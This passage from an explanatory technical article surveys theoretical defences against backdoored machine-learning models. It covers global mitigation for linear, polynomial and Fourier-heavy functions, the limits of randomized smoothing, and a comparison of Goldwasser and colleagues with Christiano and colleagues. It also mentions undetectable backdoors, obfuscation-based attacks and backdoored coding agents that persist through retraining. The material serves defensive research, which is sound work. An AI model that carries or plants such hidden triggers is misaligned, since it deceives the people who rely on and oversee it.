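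The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that 10-kilometre margin. Adding a random offset and then rounding the answer reduces this influence, but even with rounding to steps of 50 kilometres, the attacker has up to a 20% chance of changing the result.

An improved version prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. It compares the model's answers with trusted labels, estimates the bias and subtracts it. It then divides the results into groups, takes the median of each and averages the medians. Taking the median of group averages, as one of the federated defences does, would be less robust here. If a third of the results were very wrong, more than half of all groups of two would contain at least one, and a single extreme value can badly distort an average.

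This version turns an error of $\delta/n$ in the model into an error of at most about

$$\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\ln s}{s^{1/4}}\right)\delta$$

where $s$ is also the number of trusted examples. The second term falls slowly. It is still 0.44 with a million examples, and unless there are close to a million readings, anyone with that much trusted data could simply fit a new linear model.

### Curved relationships

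The same approach works if the true labels are close to a polynomial of degree $d$, which can also include products and powers of the readings. The mitigator picks $d+1$ points on a line through $x^*$, fits a curve to the model's outputs at those points and reads off its value at $x^*$. Each random point still looks like ordinary data.

The errors grow much faster, however. The model must be more accurate than the final answer by a factor of

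$$4\,(80nd^2)^d$$

With 100 readings and $d = 2$, this is about four billion.

A better method could reduce the constants but probably could not avoid such growth. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for a closely related guarantee by comparing two functions on a ball of radius 1. One is 0 everywhere, and for $d = 2$ the other is $1 - \lVert x\rVert^2$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the centre. The second function equals 1 at the centre, but with 100 readings it is below 0.1 at 99.5% of the points in the ball, because nearly all of them are close to the surface. A model that always answers 0 approximates both functions well, so we cannot tell from its answers whether the value at the centre should be 0 or 1.

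### Rebuilding a rule from yes-or-no inputs

Global mitigation works for some rules whose inputs have only two values. Suppose a factory has 100 sensors that report +1 for normal or −1 for a fault, and the correct output is the majority of three of them:

$$h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3$$

Every function of such inputs is a sum of this kind, with a weight for each possible product of inputs. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least $\tau$. Here $\tau = 0.5$, because four products have weights with an absolute value of 0.5 and the rest have a weight of zero.

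A backdoored model might follow this rule except when 40 other sensors show a secret pattern. Such a rare exception hardly changes the weights. If the mean squared error of both the model and the heavy function is at most $(\tau/6)^2$, no weight can shift by more than $\tau/3$. In the backdoored model, the four real products therefore still have weights of at least 0.33, and the others have weights of at most 0.17.

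The mitigator makes use of this gap:

1. It queries the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the products with large weights without trying all $2^{100}$ possibilities.
2. It ignores the model's weights and estimates new ones for these products from trusted labelled examples.
3. It adds up the products with their new weights to form a clean model.

The suspect model contributes only the list of products, and this list will almost certainly be the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. An attacker could change the list only by making the model too inaccurate to meet the condition.

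The limit is stricter for rules with yes-or-no outputs, where the model may be wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. For the majority of three sensors, this is one in 576. A rule that depends on six sensors can have weights as small as 1/32, which lowers the limit to about one in 147,000.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a more common way to protect a model without inspecting it. The defender runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. This can work against evasion attacks because a clean model usually gives the right answer for most nearby inputs.

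An attacker can also corrupt those nearby inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this causes no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. When each input consists of 100 readings, a ball with half the radius of the whole input space contains less than one part in $10^{30}$ of the space's volume. Smoothing within that ball would return the attacker's answer every time, whereas the linear mitigator would mostly query points outside it.

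A wider range of alterations does not solve the problem. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that the defender has to fix the range in advance and that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade any fixed choice. Smoothing can also make the model less accurate.

Changing the input works if the defender knows where the trigger has to be. One of the undetectable backdoors from 2022 is triggered by a digital signature in the last few values of the input. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that replacing those values with random ones disables it, even if the defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Blanking out one corner of the picture would also have removed the trigger from the handwritten digits in the BadNets experiment. This method does not work against a sticker that can be anywhere in a photograph, because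 there is no fixed area to erase.

### Mitigation must be cheaper than retraining

A defender with enough trusted examples can always replace the suspect model by training a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. In this table, $\delta$ is the error the defender will accept in the answer, except in the improved linear version, where the formula given earlier applies.

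| True labels close to | Queries to the model | Trusted examples | Accuracy the model needs | Learning without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function, basic version | At most $640s$ per answer | None | Within $\delta/(20n)$ on 99% of inputs | At least on the order of $n$ examples |
| A linear function, improved version | $2s$ per answer | $s$ | Within $\delta/n$ on 90% of inputs | At least on the order of $n$ examples |
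| A polynomial of degree $d$ | $s(d+1)$ per answer | None | Within $\delta/(4(80nd^2)^d)$ on all but $1/(20d)$ of inputs | $n^{\Omega(d)}$ examples |
| A Fourier-heavy yes-or-no function | Polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$, once | On the order of $(s+\log(1/\tau))/(\tau^2(\varepsilon_1-4\varepsilon_0))$ | Wrong on at most $\varepsilon_0 \leq (\tau/12)^2$ of inputs | A known method takes time $n^{\log n}$ for functions of degree $\log n$ |

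In $n^{\Omega(d)}$, the exponent grows at least in proportion to $d$, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the error rate allowed in the new model. A few hundred trusted examples may be enough to train a replacement for a linear function of 100 readings, so mitigation has little advantage over retraining unless such examples are very scarce. Its advantage is larger for complicated yes-or-no rules. For example, there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six sensors out of 100, and trying them all would take far longer than reading a short list of products from an existing model.

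The assumptions about the true labels cannot simply be dropped. Suppose a separate coin toss decided each input's correct label. The labels of some inputs would then reveal nothing about the others, so querying the model would be no more useful than collecting ordinary examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that ordinary learning from about $2(k+q)$ examples could then replace a mitigator that uses $k$ examples and $q$ queries.

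They also apply an earlier theorem about methods that must work for every distribution of inputs. For such methods, being able to query a correct labelling function does not make learning substantially easier, so even a completely correct model would save the defender little work. Their methods therefore assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed, meaning that every possible input is equally likely.

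### Who chooses the input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a related defence that does try to detect something. It checks whether a particular input is the trigger, at the moment when the model has to process it. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
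2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

The two papers appeared in the same year and make nearly opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls.

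| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true labels | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input | The attacker | Chance |
| True labels | May be noisy | Match a function in the class exactly |
| What the defender sees | The model's answers | The whole model |
| Trusted labelled examples | Needed for some methods | None |
| What the defender produces | An answer that the backdoor cannot influence | A decision about whether the input is the trigger |

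The assumption of Goldwasser and colleagues fits road signs better, because an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign chooses the input. Christiano and colleagues need a random trigger because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses the sample to predict the answer at the given input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. The method adapts voting among models trained on separate data.

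The samples must be small enough that they are unlikely to include an input the attacker changed, but large enough to give good predictions. If the attacker changes at most one input in 10,000, the proof uses samples of about 2,000 inputs. With a VC dimension of 10 and enough repetitions, the defender then wins at least 98.5% of the time.

This guarantee is little use for large networks, because the VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million. If one road sign in a million has a yellow note on it for innocent reasons, a backdoor triggered by such notes changes about one input in a million, which is probably too many for the theorem to guarantee anything better than guessing.

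Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The defender counts the tests that the tree applies to an input and rejects the input if there are too many. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a long series of tests to single them out. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints and uniformly random inputs, at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs go through 20 or more tests, so rejecting those inputs would cause few false alarms.

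If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence exists for circuits in general. The attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker can then change a program's output at a single random input, and even a defender who has both the program and that input cannot efficiently detect the change. Choudhary and colleagues note that such obfuscation is still impractical, so a carmaker is unlikely to face this attack soon.

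### How far this is from a road-sign classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues report no experiments and call their evidence preliminary. Tests of their method on real networks are hard to find. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make representative examples of triggered inputs hard to obtain. Oblivious defence needs no such examples, but Kaneko's experiments test reconstruction of the trigger rule, not oblivious defence.

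A road-sign classifier does not meet the conditions of any of the theorems. If every combination of pixel values were equally likely, almost every picture would look like static. A network trained on road signs has no correct answer for such a picture, so querying it there would reveal nothing about a stop sign. Using real photographs would not be enough, because the method also needs points on a line between them, and the midpoint between a stop sign and a speed-limit sign is a double exposure of the two.

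The class of a sign is not a linear function of its pixels either. Even if it were, the basic method would multiply the model's errors by up to about 61,000, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers.

Fine-tuning on clean data is easier to apply, and it also doesn't require deciding whether a backdoor exists. But Choudhary and colleagues found that its effect on the success of their undetectable backdoor varied across networks and datasets, and they consider it unreliable by itself. The backdoors in coding agents also survived further training on harmless tasks almost unchanged.

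A closer parallel comes from differential privacy, where a server adds random noise to its answers. *GPM* (2025) considers a compromised software library whose noise looks normal but contains a pattern along a secret direction, which lets the attacker remove much of the protection. The proposed remedy is to keep only the length of each noise vector and give it a new random direction:

$$\text{noise} = \sigma\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\mathbf{u}$$

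Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the suspect noise, $\mathbf{u}$ is the new direction and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The server does not need to test the library first, but it needs a trustworthy source of randomness for $\mathbf{u}$. The remedy works because untampered noise has no preferred direction, so rotating it does not change its distribution.

Road signs would need a similar property that lets a defender infer one picture's label from the labels of other, apparently unrelated pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world data have such properties. They also suggest using the model's architecture or weights, which their current methods do not use. In an edge-to-cloud pipeline, their existing theorems are better suited to simple sensor rules and numerical estimates than to camera images, provided that the readings are close to uniformly distributed and the model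 is extremely accurate.
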